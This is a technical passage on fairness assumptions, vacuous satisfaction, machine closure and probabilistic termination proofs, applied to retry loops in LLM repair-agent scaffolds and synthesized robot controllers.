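State-action fairness applies only if some state and action recur infinitely often. If the state includes the repair agent's history, which grows after every failed round, no state occurs twice. The condition in the formula is never met, so every infinite run counts as fair, including the run in which every reply is an apology. This conclusion about model calls is a direct inference from the definitions, not a published result about language models.

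Van Glabbeek and Höfner proved that, in systems that may be infinite, strong fairness towards individual transitions guarantees the goal only if every infinite run that misses the goal contains a loop. Their example is a program that increases `y`. This kind of fairness guarantees that the program finishes if we draw it with one state for "`y` is positive", but not if we draw a separate state for each value of `y`.

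So adding one bit of memory to the state made state-action fairness exclude more runs, and adding the whole conversation makes it exclude none.

Stochastic fairness doesn't guarantee success in a growing conversation either. Every prompt is new, so each can have a different chance of success, and the chances can shrink as van Glabbeek described. If the chance is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, the model has a chance of exactly 1/2 of never succeeding. A history full of failed patches might well lower the next attempt's chance of success.

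A scaffold could avoid the growing state by starting every attempt from the same prompt. The fairness assumption would then apply, but it may be false. If the first attempt fails, a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt will fail forever, and so will a scaffold that caches replies. Garby and colleagues' interpreter lets each reply depend on the call number as well as the prompt, so the same prompt can get different replies. But their theorems for every possible model still cover one that fails on every call. When they need probabilities, they separately assume that the replies are independent random draws from the model's distribution.

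Prompts can't grow forever, because every model has a maximum input length. If the scaffold shortens the history to fit, there are only finitely many possible prompts, and an endless run must repeat at least one of them infinitely often. This makes the fairness assumption useful only in theory. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of one million tokens, there are about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ prompts of the maximum length, so the first repetition could come long after any real run would have ended.

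Another option is to stop tying the assumption to particular states and treat "the model returns a working patch" as one task, whatever the prompt:

$$\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\text{asked} \Rightarrow \mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\text{working patch}$$

A growing history doesn't weaken this assumption. The assumption gives a short proof that the repair agent eventually merges a patch. If the agent never merged anything, it would call the model infinitely often, so the model would eventually return a working patch, and the scaffold would merge it.

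The assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, but writing the proof can still expose mistakes in the scaffold, as it does for the alternating bit protocol. For example, one version of the repair agent lets the model read files. If a reply contains both a request to read a file and a working patch, the scaffold reads the file and returns to the top of the loop without testing the patch. A model that put both in every reply would satisfy the assumption, but the agent would never merge anything. Someone trying to write the proof would discover this and could fix it by making the scaffold test any patch before it handles the request.

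### How long is "eventually"?

Fairness assumptions exclude only infinite runs. If every call returns, a repair agent with a budget of ten rounds has no infinite runs, so fairness excludes nothing and the agent can still give up after ten failures. This is again an inference about model calls, but it holds for any finite budget. A model that fails a million times and then always succeeds satisfies every fairness assumption above, yet an agent with a budget of a million rounds would give up before the first success.

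Alur and Henzinger, in *Finitary Fairness*, propose a stronger assumption. They begin with two processes, which we can call $A$ and $B$, and the schedule

$$A\,B\;\;A\,A\,B\;\;A\,A\,A\,B\;\;A\,A\,A\,A\,B\;\dots$$

Both processes get infinitely many turns, so the schedule is fair, but $B$ waits longer each time. A schedule is *$k$-bounded* if neither process ever gets more than $k$ turns in a row. The schedule above isn't $k$-bounded for any $k$. *Finitary fairness* requires every run to have some bound $k$. The bound may differ between runs, and nobody needs to know it.

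Alur and Henzinger argue that it is realistic to assume a scheduler's waits are bounded. A fair scheduler that has finite memory and makes no random choices must be bounded, because it would need ever more memory to count the turns if it kept lengthening the wait.

The stronger assumption of finitary fairness also makes it possible to ensure that processes reach agreement when one of them may fail and their communication has no timing guarantees. This is impossible under ordinary fairness.

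This assumption also simplifies proofs of termination. Alur and Henzinger add a whole-number variable to the program, with an unspecified starting value, that limits how long a possible step can be delayed. They can then prove termination with a quantity that shrinks at every step, as for a loop with a step budget. The repair agent's loop behaves as if it had a step budget of unknown size.

This still doesn't help in choosing a real budget. Chatterjee and Henzinger point out in *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games* that ordinary and finitary liveness coincide for a goal the system has to reach only once. If the agent merges a patch after a million rounds, the bound for that run is a million.

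Ordinary fairness and a finitary requirement differ when requests keep arriving. Suppose the agent repairs one bug after another and needs twice as many rounds for each bug as for the one before. Ordinary fairness allows this, since the agent eventually repairs every bug, but a finitary requirement doesn't, since no single bound on the number of rounds covers all the repairs. Chatterjee and Henzinger give the similar example of a lift that answers every call but takes longer and longer to arrive.

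To prove that the repair agent succeeds within its budget, we need a bound that is known in advance and holds for every run, such as at most nine rejected replies in a row. A budget of ten rounds is then enough. Unlike the other fairness assumptions, this one is a safety property, so a log with ten rejected replies in a row would disprove it.

A bound on consecutive failures is also much harder to justify. Alur and Henzinger's argument for bounds excludes schedulers that make random choices, and most language models choose their replies at random. If each attempt has the same non-zero chance of failing, independently of the others, then any number of failures in a row is possible, however unlikely.

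## How can a proof that assumes fairness hold while the task never gets done?

A proof that uses a fairness assumption establishes a statement of the form

$$A \Rightarrow G$$

where $A$ is the assumption and $G$ is the goal. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so a run that breaks the assumption satisfies the statement whether or not the task gets done. Logicians call this *vacuous* satisfaction.

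For the repair agent, $A$ was the assumption that the model eventually returns a working patch if the scaffold keeps calling it. If every reply is an apology, $A$ is false and the agent never merges anything. The theorem is still true because it is conditional on $A$.

The program can also break the assumption itself. Suppose we had simply assumed that the model returns working patches infinitely often, and someone wrote this scaffold:

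```
def repair(repo, bug_report):
    while True:
        sleep(60)
```

The model never returns a patch because the scaffold never calls it. The assumption is false in every run, so this useless program provably satisfies $A \Rightarrow G$. *Assumption falsification* means meeting a specification by making its assumption impossible to satisfy.

The previous section's assumption is harder for a scaffold to make false, because it requires a working patch only if the scaffold keeps calling the model. The sleeping scaffold never calls it, so the assumption is true, the goal fails, and the theorem can't be proved. But a scaffold can call the model forever and make success impossible, for example by cutting off every reply before it is long enough to hold a working patch. The assumption is then false again, so the theorem holds for an agent that can never repair anything.

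These mistakes are easy to spot in a short program, but a study of robots found that they are harder to spot when the assumption depends on records the program keeps for itself.

### A robot that stops trying to move

*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that retry failed actions. The controllers contain no language model, but they are like a scaffold in that they start actions, such as moving or grasping, whose success depends on something outside them.

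The researchers generate these controllers from a specification, which lists assumptions about the environment and guarantees for the controller. A tool called slugs searches for a controller that meets the guarantees in every environment that meets the assumptions. This is *reactive synthesis*, and a specification is *realisable* if such a controller exists. The search treats the environment as an opponent, so it models failures as demonic choices.

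In one task, a simulated robot must fetch butter and bread from a kitchen and put them on the dining table. Moving, grabbing and placing can each fail, and the controller must log every failure before it does anything else. If the environment can make every move fail, no controller can guarantee delivering the food, so the specification needs an assumption about retries.

The tool accepts liveness assumptions only in the form "infinitely often, $p$", where $p$ describes one step and the next. Conner and colleagues' first version, for moves, was

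$$\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}(\text{attempt} \Rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{success})$$

The formula looks like "attempts eventually succeed". What it requires is that at infinitely many steps, either the controller isn't attempting a move or the move succeeds next. Here is a run in which every move fails:

| Step | Action | Is "attempt ⇒ success next" true? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move | No, the move fails |
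| 2 | Log the failure | Yes, there is no attempt |
| 3 | Move | No, the move fails |
| 4 | Log the failure | Yes, there is no attempt |

The condition is true at every second step, and therefore infinitely often. The logging rule makes the formula true in every run that the task allows, so the formula excludes no runs. The environment can still fail every move, so the tool correctly reports that no controller exists. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that specifications in this format often contain parts that add nothing, and built a tool to locate them.

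The same formula works for a simulated coffee machine because its controller doesn't have to log a failure before retrying. The controller can try to grind the beans at every step, and the formula then requires a success. Whether the fairness assumption requires a success therefore depends on what the program does between attempts.

### The pending flag

An obvious repair is to add a flag, *pending*, which the controller sets when it attempts an action and clears only when the action succeeds:

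$$\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}(\text{pending} \Rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{success})$$

The flag stays set during the logging step, so logging no longer makes the condition true. If the controller keeps retrying a move and the environment makes it fail every time, the environment now breaks its assumption. With this change, the delivery task became realisable.

But a move can succeed only if the controller attempts one. Suppose the controller attempts a move, the move fails, and the controller never attempts another. Then the flag stays set, no move succeeds, and the condition is false at every later step. This violates the assumption about the environment, even though the environment had no way to satisfy it, so the controller no longer has to complete the task.

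The tool returned controllers that do this, including one with 108 states. From state 63, a run can enter a cycle made up of states 72, 73 and 83, where the controller activates `place_item` over and over. Whether a placement succeeds or fails, the controller never activates `move_robot` again, and the flag for moving stays set. No transition leaves these three states, and the task is unfinished in all of them, so the robot never completes the delivery. Conner and colleagues found twelve such traps in this controller.

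The controller still has to obey its safety rules inside the cycle. In the format the tool uses, breaking a liveness assumption cancels only the controller's liveness guarantees. Under *strict* semantics, the controller may also break a safety guarantee only after the environment has broken an assumption. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) gives an example of what this prevents. The environment must switch on a signal $q$ at least once every two rounds, and may do so only while the controller's signal $r$ is on. By keeping $r$ off for two rounds, against its own guarantees, the controller could force the environment to break one of these assumptions. Under strict semantics, this strategy doesn't satisfy the specification, because the controller breaks its guarantee first.

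Conner and colleagues also tried adding a liveness guarantee that, infinitely often, either the flag is clear or the controller is retrying. For the coffee machine and the delivery task, the tool returned the same two controllers as before, including the traps. Abandoning the move cancels every liveness guarantee, including the new one. A safety rule wouldn't have this weakness if, for example, it required the controller to follow each logged failure with either a retry or an explicit abort. Conner and colleagues mention such rules as an alternative but didn't test them.

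### Making failure part of the goal

Their preferred version, *System-Goal*, makes no liveness assumption about the environment. It changes the controller's goal to

$$\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}(\text{goal} \vee \text{an action has just failed})$$

So the controller reaches the goal in any run with only finitely many failures. After the last failure, the second half of the formula is never true again, so the first half must be true infinitely often. For a delivery, finishing once is enough, because the robot's `finished` flag stays set.

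The condition is now about failures, which the environment chooses, so the controller can't satisfy the formula by doing nothing. If the robot settles into a cycle where no action fails and the delivery never happens, the formula is false. A controller could still exploit an action that is bound to fail, so the specification has to rule out such attempts. In the delivery task, for instance, the robot may try to grab an item only if both are in the same place.

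If failures keep recurring, even with successes in between, the formula is true but the goal may never be reached. Most real components fail now and then for as long as they run, so the condition that failures eventually stop is usually false over an infinite run.

Because the controller is finite, the guarantee also bounds how many consecutive steps without a failure the controller needs to finish the task. One of the System-Goal controllers for the delivery task has 47 states, so in any 47 consecutive steps without a failure, it must visit some state twice. If the goal didn't occur between the two visits, the environment could repeat that stretch forever, giving a run with finitely many failures that never reaches the goal. The guarantee rules that out, so this controller finishes the delivery within any 47 such steps. This bound follows from Conner and colleagues' guarantee, though they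 don't state it. Finishing still depends on the environment allowing a long enough stretch without failures.

### How often the traps occurred

Conner and colleagues compared these versions on six tasks. After each synthesis, an *auditor* searched the controller's graph for cycles from which no path leads to the goal. In the table, "passed" means the tool found a controller and the auditor found no such cycle in it.

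| Task | System-Goal | Plain formula | Pending flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine whose actions never fail | Passed | Same specification | Same specification |
| Coffee machine whose actions can fail | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| River-crossing puzzle | Passed | No controller exists | Passed |
| Delivery | Passed | No controller exists | Trap in all 44 trials |
| Delivery with closed cupboards | Passed | No controller exists | Trap in the only trial |
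| Quadcopter flight | Passed | Passed | Trap in both trials |

The 44 trials cover two ways of encoding the robot's actions and 22 orders of the variables. The order can affect which valid controller the tool returns, so trying many orders keeps the result from depending on one unlucky choice. There is less evidence for the last two tasks because each trial took hours.

The time and memory the searches used did not reveal the traps. For the basic delivery task, searches with the pending flag used about as much memory as searches with System-Goal and took 1.4 to 2 times as long. The audit never took more than 76 milliseconds.

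The plain formula passed on the quadcopter because the goal there was weaker. The controller had to end the flight as either "finished" or "failed", like a scaffold that reports "done" or "gave up". The researchers also flew a real drone more than a dozen times with System-Goal controllers. On several flights the drone briefly lost position tracking, and each time the controller logged the failure and landed.

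Passing the audit means that a path to the goal exists from every state the controller can reach. But a run may stay in a cycle and never take such a path.

### Detecting assumptions that the program can break

The auditor examines one finished controller, whereas Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, look for the fault in the specification. They call a specification *non-well-separated* if a controller can satisfy it by preventing the environment from meeting the assumptions.

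The test keeps the assumptions, removes every rule that restricts the controller, and replaces the controller's goal with "false", which no controller can reach. If the tool still finds a winning controller, that controller must win by making the environment break an assumption. For example, because the test removes the rules for setting and clearing the pending flag, the controller can win by keeping the flag set and never attempting a move.

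Maoz and Ringert applied their tools to 79 specifications and found that the problem was common. The tools can also reduce the assumptions to a *core*, a minimal set that is enough to cause the problem.

Failing the test shows only that a controller could exploit the assumptions. In Conner and colleagues' experiments, every trap came from a specification that failed the test. But the river-crossing and coffee-machine specifications with the pending flag also failed it, and their controllers had no traps.

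Some specifications fail the test for reasons unrelated to retries. In the delivery task, the test failed on the assumption that the robot never carries the snacks together with another item. A separate rule stops the controller from grabbing a second item, but the test removes the controller's rules, so the controller could grab two items and make the assumption false. Conner and colleagues reworded this assumption and similar ones to concern the next state instead of the current one. This fixed the problem in all seven specifications they checked. Five of them then passed the test, but the two with the pending flag still failed and still produced traps.

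### Controllers that leave the assumption achievable

Another approach is to change the synthesis so that it never returns a controller of this kind. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, illustrate the problem with a maze of two rows and three columns, where only the middle column connects the rows. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. An obstacle also moves through the maze and is assumed to keep visiting the other two corners, so it can't block the middle column forever.

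The sensible behavior is for the robot to wait for the obstacle to pass and then cross. The controller that slugs returned instead waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then drives the robot to the lower left corner and keeps it there. The obstacle can never visit that corner again, so the assumption about the obstacle is false, and the robot meets its specification without ever reaching the upper left.

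Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement called *non-conflictingness*. After every finite beginning of a run, the environment must still be able to satisfy its liveness assumptions. The robot can't park in the corner under this rule, and their algorithm returns the sensible controller. The algorithm's running time grows with the square of the problem size, as the usual algorithm's does.

If the environment meets its assumptions whenever the controller lets it, every run then satisfies both the assumptions and the goal. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) has the same aim and uses controllers that never prevent the environment from meeting an assumption.

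For a language-model agent, a similar requirement would rule out a scaffold that cuts replies too short or lets a patch delete the only copy of the repository. The requirement would keep success possible, but the model could still fail every time.

### Machine closure

Non-conflictingness is an instance of an older condition called *machine closure*, which Lamport credits in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (2019) to his 1991 paper with Martín Abadi. Let $S$ be a safety property that describes the steps a program may take, and let $L$ be an assumption about its infinite runs. The pair is machine closed if every finite sequence of states that satisfies $S$ can be extended to an infinite run that satisfies both $S$ and $L$. For Majumdar and colleagues, $S$ contains the runs that the controller allows, and $L$ is the assumption about the environment.

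When this condition fails, the program can "paint itself into a corner" (Lamport, *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, 2000). *Machine Closure* (2020) compares this to walking into a dead end because one can see only the next step.

In an example from Lamport's 2019 note, a variable $x$ starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. The assumption is that $x$ is odd infinitely often. Once a step multiplies $x$ by 2, 4 or 6, $x$ stays even forever, so the assumption can no longer hold. The assumption therefore forbids steps that the program allows, although it appears to be only about the long run.

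In the 2000 paper, Lamport argues that machine closure is the only sensible general definition of fairness. Under this definition, $L$ is a fairness property for $S$ exactly when the pair is machine closed. Apt, Francez and Katz had earlier proposed essentially the same condition, which they called *feasibility*, as a requirement on a whole programming language rather than a single program. Weak and strong fairness, described in the previous section, meet this condition if they apply to steps that the program itself can take.

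If machine closure holds, the fairness assumption can't change which safety properties the program has. Suppose that every run satisfying $S$ and $L$ has some safety property $P$, but some run of the program violates $P$. Because $P$ is a safety property, a finite beginning of that run already violates $P$, and so does every run that extends it. By machine closure, we can extend this beginning to a run that satisfies both $S$ and $L$. That run violates $P$, which contradicts what we supposed.

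### A loop with five attempts

Machine closure often fails when a program has a step budget. Suppose the repair agent stops after five attempts, and we assume that the patch eventually passes the tests. After five failures, the agent reports "gave up" and stops. No continuation of that run contains a passing patch, so the program and the assumption together aren't machine closed.

Assuming that the patch eventually passes removes every run with five failures and leaves only those in which one of the five attempts passes. With only five attempts, this assumption is stronger than it sounds, because it implies that if the first four fail, the fifth must pass.

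The fairness assumption also lets us prove false safety properties. Together with the program, it implies that the agent never reports "gave up", but the real program can report it. Someone who trusted that proof might delete the code that handles the report.

For a loop with a budget, the previous section's assumption about a model that is asked infinitely often is machine closed only because it excludes no runs.

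No other machine-closed assumption can guarantee a patch from the capped agent either. If every call returns, each run of the agent ends, and its only continuation repeats the last state. A machine-closed assumption has to allow that continuation, so it can't exclude any completed run, including one that ends without a patch. Any assumption strong enough to guarantee a patch must therefore make a claim about the particular attempts the agent gets. It is better to state that claim openly, for example as "the model never fails five times in a row", because a log of five straight failures would then disprove it.

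### Assumptions that a log can refute

No one can refute a machine-closed assumption from a finite log, because the program can always continue from that point in a way that makes the assumption true.

Dijkstra argued that fairness is a meaningless requirement because nobody can refute it by watching a program for a finite time. Schneider and Lamport (1988), in *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, replied that the same argument would make termination meaningless, since it can't be refuted that way either. Lamport later added that the real argument for fairness is that it is useful for reasoning about concurrent systems.

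The reply justifies using fairness in proofs, but it doesn't help someone who operates an agent. The operator can never tell from a log that the assumption is false, and so can't tell that the theorem no longer applies. Alur and Henzinger's finitary fairness has the same drawback, because its bound is unknown and no wait, however long, contradicts it.

A fixed bound is a safety property, as the previous section explained, so the scaffold can monitor it. For the assumption that the model succeeds at least once in every $K$ attempts, a counter is enough:

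```
        if passed:
            failures = 0
        else:
            failures = failures + 1
            if failures == K:
                return ("assumption broken", history)
```

With this check in the repair agent's loop, we can prove without any assumption about the model's answers that, if every call returns, every run either merges a working patch within $K$ attempts or reports that the fairness assumption is broken.

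For a single bug, this is just a step budget of $K$ with a more informative message. It does more than a step budget when the scaffold keeps the counter across bugs. With a budget of 5 attempts per bug and $K = 20$, the agent reports a broken assumption after failing on four bugs in a row. The operator can then change the model, restore a backup or ask a person for help, and should stop relying on any other proof that uses the same assumption.

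Conner and colleagues' auditor can check a limit on consecutive failures, but its counter resets whenever the controller takes a different action. A controller that fails, logs the failure and retries could therefore continue forever without reaching the limit. The researchers left these limits unset in their experiments.

Counting failed attempts also misses a program that stops trying. In the cycle of states 72, 73 and 83, the robot makes no more moves, so a counter of failed moves would never increase. The pending flag stays set throughout the cycle, so a monitor that limits how many steps the flag may stay set would eventually raise an alarm, whichever side had caused the problem.

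In reactive synthesis, a fixed bound is a safety assumption. Under strict semantics, breaking a safety assumption releases the controller from its safety guarantees as well as its liveness guarantees. A specification that assumed one success in every $K$ moves would place no restrictions on the robot after $K$ failures in a row, so the designer has to specify separately what the robot does then, such as stopping where it is. The repair agent doesn't have this problem, because the proof that it never merges a failing patch makes no assumption about the model.

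The remaining difficulty is choosing $K$. If it is too small, bad luck alone will set off the alarm, and if it is too large, the agent will waste many attempts before anyone notices.

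## What changes when each attempt is assumed to succeed with some probability?

Under a fairness assumption, the repair agent eventually succeeds, but we can't tell when. If we instead know a number $d > 0$ such that every attempt succeeds with probability at least $d$, whatever happened before it, we can calculate a minimum probability that the agent finishes within its budget. Stochastic fairness also treats outcomes as random, but it leaves their probabilities unknown, so it doesn't give us this bound.

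Let the budget be $K$ attempts. The first attempt fails with probability at most $1-d$. If it fails, the next one also fails with probability at most $1-d$, because the assumption holds after every history, and the same goes for each later attempt. Multiplying these probabilities gives

$$P(\text{all } K \text{ attempts fail}) \le (1-d)^K$$

The average number of attempts has a limit too. An agent without a budget makes attempt $k+1$ only if the first $k$ attempts all failed. To get the average, we add up the probabilities that it makes a first attempt, a second, a third and so on:

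$$\text{average number of attempts} \le 1 + (1-d) + (1-d)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{d}$$

If $d = 0.3$, the agent needs at most about 3.3 attempts on average. The chance that every attempt fails is at most 16.8% after five attempts and 2.8% after ten. It falls below 1% after 13 attempts and below one in a million after 39.

So if every call returns, a repair agent with a budget of ten attempts merges a working patch with probability at least 97%, and otherwise reports "gave up". Unlike the earlier assumption of at most nine rejected replies in a row, the probability assumption allows all ten attempts to fail.

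### The chance must hold after every failure

The attempts don't have to be independent. Suppose the model succeeds with probability 0.3 after a vague test log and 0.6 after a precise one. Each attempt's chance of success then depends on the attempt before, but it never falls below 0.3, so the bound holds with $d = 0.3$. The bound would still hold if an adversary watched the run so far and picked the next attempt's chance, as long as it picked at least 0.3.

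An average success probability of 0.3 per attempt does not guarantee the bound for $d = 0.3$. Suppose a model always repairs 30% of bugs and never repairs the other 70%. For a bug picked at random, each attempt considered on its own succeeds with probability 0.3. But after one failure we know the model can't repair that bug, so the chance of success drops to zero. Ten attempts therefore all fail with probability 0.7, while the bound is about 0.028. The 70% is this model's error floor, the share of tasks that stay unsolved however many attempts it makes.

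A benchmark score is an average over tasks, so it can't stand in for $d$ without further evidence.

### Chances that shrink

Even if every attempt can succeed, the agent may never succeed. An earlier section mentioned a model whose chance is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, which never succeeds in half of all runs. To see why, write the chance that attempt $i$ fails as

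$$1 - \frac{1}{(i+1)^2} = \frac{i\,(i+2)}{(i+1)^2} = \frac{i}{i+1}\cdot\frac{i+2}{i+1}$$

When we multiply these for the first $n$ attempts, almost everything cancels. The factors $\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{n}{n+1}$ leave $\frac{1}{n+1}$, and the factors $\frac32\cdot\frac43\cdots\frac{n+2}{n+1}$ leave $\frac{n+2}{2}$. So

$$P(\text{the first } n \text{ attempts fail}) = \frac{n+2}{2(n+1)}$$

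This is 54.5% after ten attempts and 50.5% after a hundred, and it never falls below 50%.

Let $p_i$ be the chance that attempt $i$ succeeds after all the earlier ones failed, and suppose no $p_i$ equals 1. The agent succeeds with probability one exactly when the sum $p_1 + p_2 + \dots$ is infinite. Since $1-p \le e^{-p}$, the chance that the first $n$ attempts all fail is at most $e^{-(p_1+\dots+p_n)}$, which tends to zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, then from some attempt onwards the chances add up to less than 1. An agent that reaches that attempt succeeds with probability at most that total, so there is a positive probability that it never succeeds.

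If the success probabilities of successive attempts are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they add up to about 0.64. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also shrink to zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the agent succeeds with probability one. Measuring a model's first ten attempts can't show which kind of sequence it will follow.

### Proving that a loop stops with probability one

A loop has *almost-sure termination* if it stops with probability one. It could still run forever, just as a coin could land tails forever, but the probability of that is zero. If the program also contains demonic choices, which are made by an adversary, the loop must stop with probability one whatever the adversary chooses.

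McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2017) prove this in *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* for programs that mix random and demonic choice. The programs are written in Dijkstra's language of guarded commands, extended with random choice. The logic assigns each outcome of a demonic choice the lowest probability that any option gives it. Suppose an adversary chooses between two coins, one that lands heads a third of the time and one that does so two thirds of the time. The guaranteed chance of heads is 1/3, and so is the guaranteed chance of tails, although every flip lands on one or the other.

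An older rule in this logic resembles the usual argument for termination. It requires a whole number that stays between two fixed limits while the loop runs and falls with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$ in every round. In rounds where it doesn't fall, it may rise. If the limits are $m$ apart, $m$ falls in a row always end the loop, and from any state the probability of this is at least $\varepsilon^m$. Every block of $m$ rounds is then like one attempt with $d = \varepsilon^m$, so the geometric bound applies. For the repair agent, the number can be 1 before the merge and 0 after it, so $m = 1$ and $\varepsilon = d$.

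The older rule doesn't work if the number can grow without limit, such as the number of failing tests in an agent that sometimes breaks things. The new rule allows this. It asks for a quantity $V$, computed from the program's state and never negative, that meets four conditions:

1. Some invariant $I$ holds throughout the loop.
2. While $I$ holds and the loop is running, $V$ is greater than zero.
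3. Every round lowers $V$ by at least $a(V)$ with probability at least $p(V)$. The functions $a$ and $p$ are positive for every positive number, and neither may increase as $V$ grows.
4. The average value of $V$ after a round is never higher than its value before the round, whatever the adversary chooses.

To see why this is enough, choose a large number $H$. While $V$ is at most $H$, each round lowers it by at least $a(H)$ with probability at least $p(H)$, so by the older rule the loop either stops or pushes $V$ above $H$. If $V$ starts at $V_0$, its average can't rise above $V_0$, so the chance that it ever exceeds $H$ is at most $V_0/H$. The chance of never stopping is therefore at most $V_0/H$ for every large $H$, so it is zero.

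One of McIver and colleagues' examples translates into a repair agent with $x$ failing tests. Each round fixes one test with probability 1/2. Otherwise, an adversary either breaks one more test or leaves the tests unchanged. With $V = x$, the worst-case average of $V$ after a round is $\frac12(x-1) + \frac12(x+1) = x$, so condition 4 holds, and the agent fixes every test with probability one.

The result depends on how many tests the adversary can break in a bad round. If it can break two, the average number of failing tests can rise by half a test per round. An agent that starts with one failing test then finishes with probability as low as $(\sqrt5-1)/2$, or about 62%. McIver and colleagues give this figure for an equivalent recursive program.

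The rule also distinguishes the two shrinking sequences. A natural choice of $V$ before attempt $i$ is 1 divided by the chance of reaching that attempt, because this keeps the average of $V$ constant. For the chances 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, this gives $V = i$, and $p(v) = 1/(v+1)$ meets condition 3. For 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it gives $V = 2i/(i+1)$, which approaches 2 but never reaches it. The chance of success shrinks towards zero as $V$ approaches 2, so $p(2)$ would have to be zero, which is not allowed under the rule. McIver and colleagues show that a loop can run forever with positive probability if it has a $V$ like this one, which has an upper limit and a constant average but isn't itself constant.

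They left open whether their rule can handle every program that stops with probability one. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024), in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, proved that it can, although its inventors had believed otherwise. A suitable $V$ exists for every such program, but no algorithm can find one in every case. The 2024 result covers programs in which each choice has finitely many options. This condition doesn't exclude agents, because a model's reply has a maximum length and is therefore one of finitely many strings.

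### Probability one with an infinite average

Stopping with probability one can still take too long to be useful. For the chances 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first $n$ attempts all fail with probability $\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1}$. The average number of attempts is therefore

$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \frac14 + \dots = \infty$$

It takes 100 attempts to get the chance of failure under 1% and a million to get it under one in a million, compared with 13 and 39 when $d = 0.3$. The average number of attempts is infinite because of rare, extremely long runs. With a budget of 1,000 attempts, the average is about 7.5.

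The agent that fixes or breaks one test with equal probability has the same problem. Starting from one failing test, it is still unfinished after 100 rounds in 8% of runs and after 10,000 rounds in 0.8%. The number of failing tests follows a *symmetric random walk*, the standard example of a program that stops with probability one but has an infinite average running time.

*Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023) distinguishes three increasingly strong guarantees for programs with demonic choice. Almost-sure termination requires the program to stop with probability one against every adversary. *Positive* almost-sure termination also requires a finite average running time against every adversary. *Bounded* almost-sure termination requires a single finite bound on that average for all adversaries. One of the paper's programs meets the second guarantee but not the third, because the longer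 an adversary keeps it in its first loop, the longer it takes on average, with no upper limit.

If each attempt by a repair agent succeeds with probability at least $d$, the agent meets the strongest requirement, because it needs at most $1/d$ attempts on average against any adversary that respects this minimum.

Once success has a probability, a designer can also weigh it against time. In *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs*, Verscht, Mertens and colleagues (2026) describe a robot five units from its goal, with five units of time. A fast step covers two units and breaks the robot with probability 0.3, and a slow step covers one unit and breaks it with probability 0.05. Taking slow steps until the last two units and then one fast step succeeds 86% of the time and leaves 1.3 units of time on average. Taking only fast steps leaves 2.8 units but succeeds 49% of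 the time, and some of the saved time comes from robots that broke early. The designer makes the choices here, not an adversary. The designer of a scaffold that can call either a cheap model or a better, slower one faces a similar decision.

### Four stages and the 4/δ bound

Many agents have to get several things right in order. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, study a pipeline in which a language model and a verifier produce verified code. (The survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, described earlier, is a different paper.) The pipeline has four stages:

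1. The model writes the code.
2. A compiler checks it.
3. The system finds invariants for the loops in the code.
4. A solver tries to prove the code correct.

In the mathematical model, each stage succeeds with the same probability $\delta$. After a success the pipeline moves to the next stage, and after a failure it repeats the current one. This makes the pipeline a *Markov chain*, a system whose next step depends only on its current state. The chain ends in a fifth state, "verified", and never leaves it.

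Each stage takes $1/\delta$ steps on average, by the same sum as before, so the whole pipeline takes

$$\frac1\delta + \frac1\delta + \frac1\delta + \frac1\delta = \frac4\delta$$

steps on average. That is 13.3 steps for $\delta = 0.3$ and 5 for $\delta = 0.8$. The pipeline also finishes with probability one for any $\delta$ above zero. McIver and colleagues' first example is the same kind of loop, a counter that falls by one with probability 1/2 in each round and otherwise stays where it is.

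Runs in Dantas and colleagues' chain take exactly $4/\delta$ steps on average, and many take longer, although the paper recommends $4/\delta$ as a worst-case ceiling for planning resources. A run is unfinished after $k$ steps if at most three of those steps succeeded. For $\delta = 0.3$, 42% of runs are unfinished after 13 steps. That share falls below 1% only after 30 steps, whereas a single stage needs 13.

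The paper also wrongly bounds the chance of needing more than $k$ steps by $\alpha(1-\delta)^k$, for a constant $\alpha$. An unfinished run may contain up to three successes, and the number of places where they can fall keeps growing with $k$, so no constant is large enough. For $\delta = 0.3$, the paper's definition of $\alpha$ gives about 13.3 if we measure the matrix by its largest row sum. At 30 steps, the bound is then 0.03%, but the true chance that a run is unfinished is 0.93%, about 30 times as high. Anyone who used the bound to set a timeout would see far more timeouts than expected.

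Elsewhere the paper gives the exact average as $4/\delta - 3$. This can't be right, because for $\delta = 1$ the formula gives one step for a four-stage pipeline.

Dantas and colleagues tested the theorem by simulating 90,000 runs, 10,000 for each value of $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.9. Every run finished, and the average number of steps stayed within 0.6% of $4/\delta$. But each run only added up four random waiting times drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes, without using a model or a verifier. The simulation confirms the arithmetic but gives no evidence that real pipelines behave like the chain. The researchers list tests with real models as future work.

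Real pipelines could differ from the chain in several ways. For example, if the solver finds that the code itself is wrong, the work has to go back to the first stage, and the chain has no such step. In the extreme case where every failure sends the work back to the start, the average for $\delta = 0.3$ rises from 13.3 steps to about 175.

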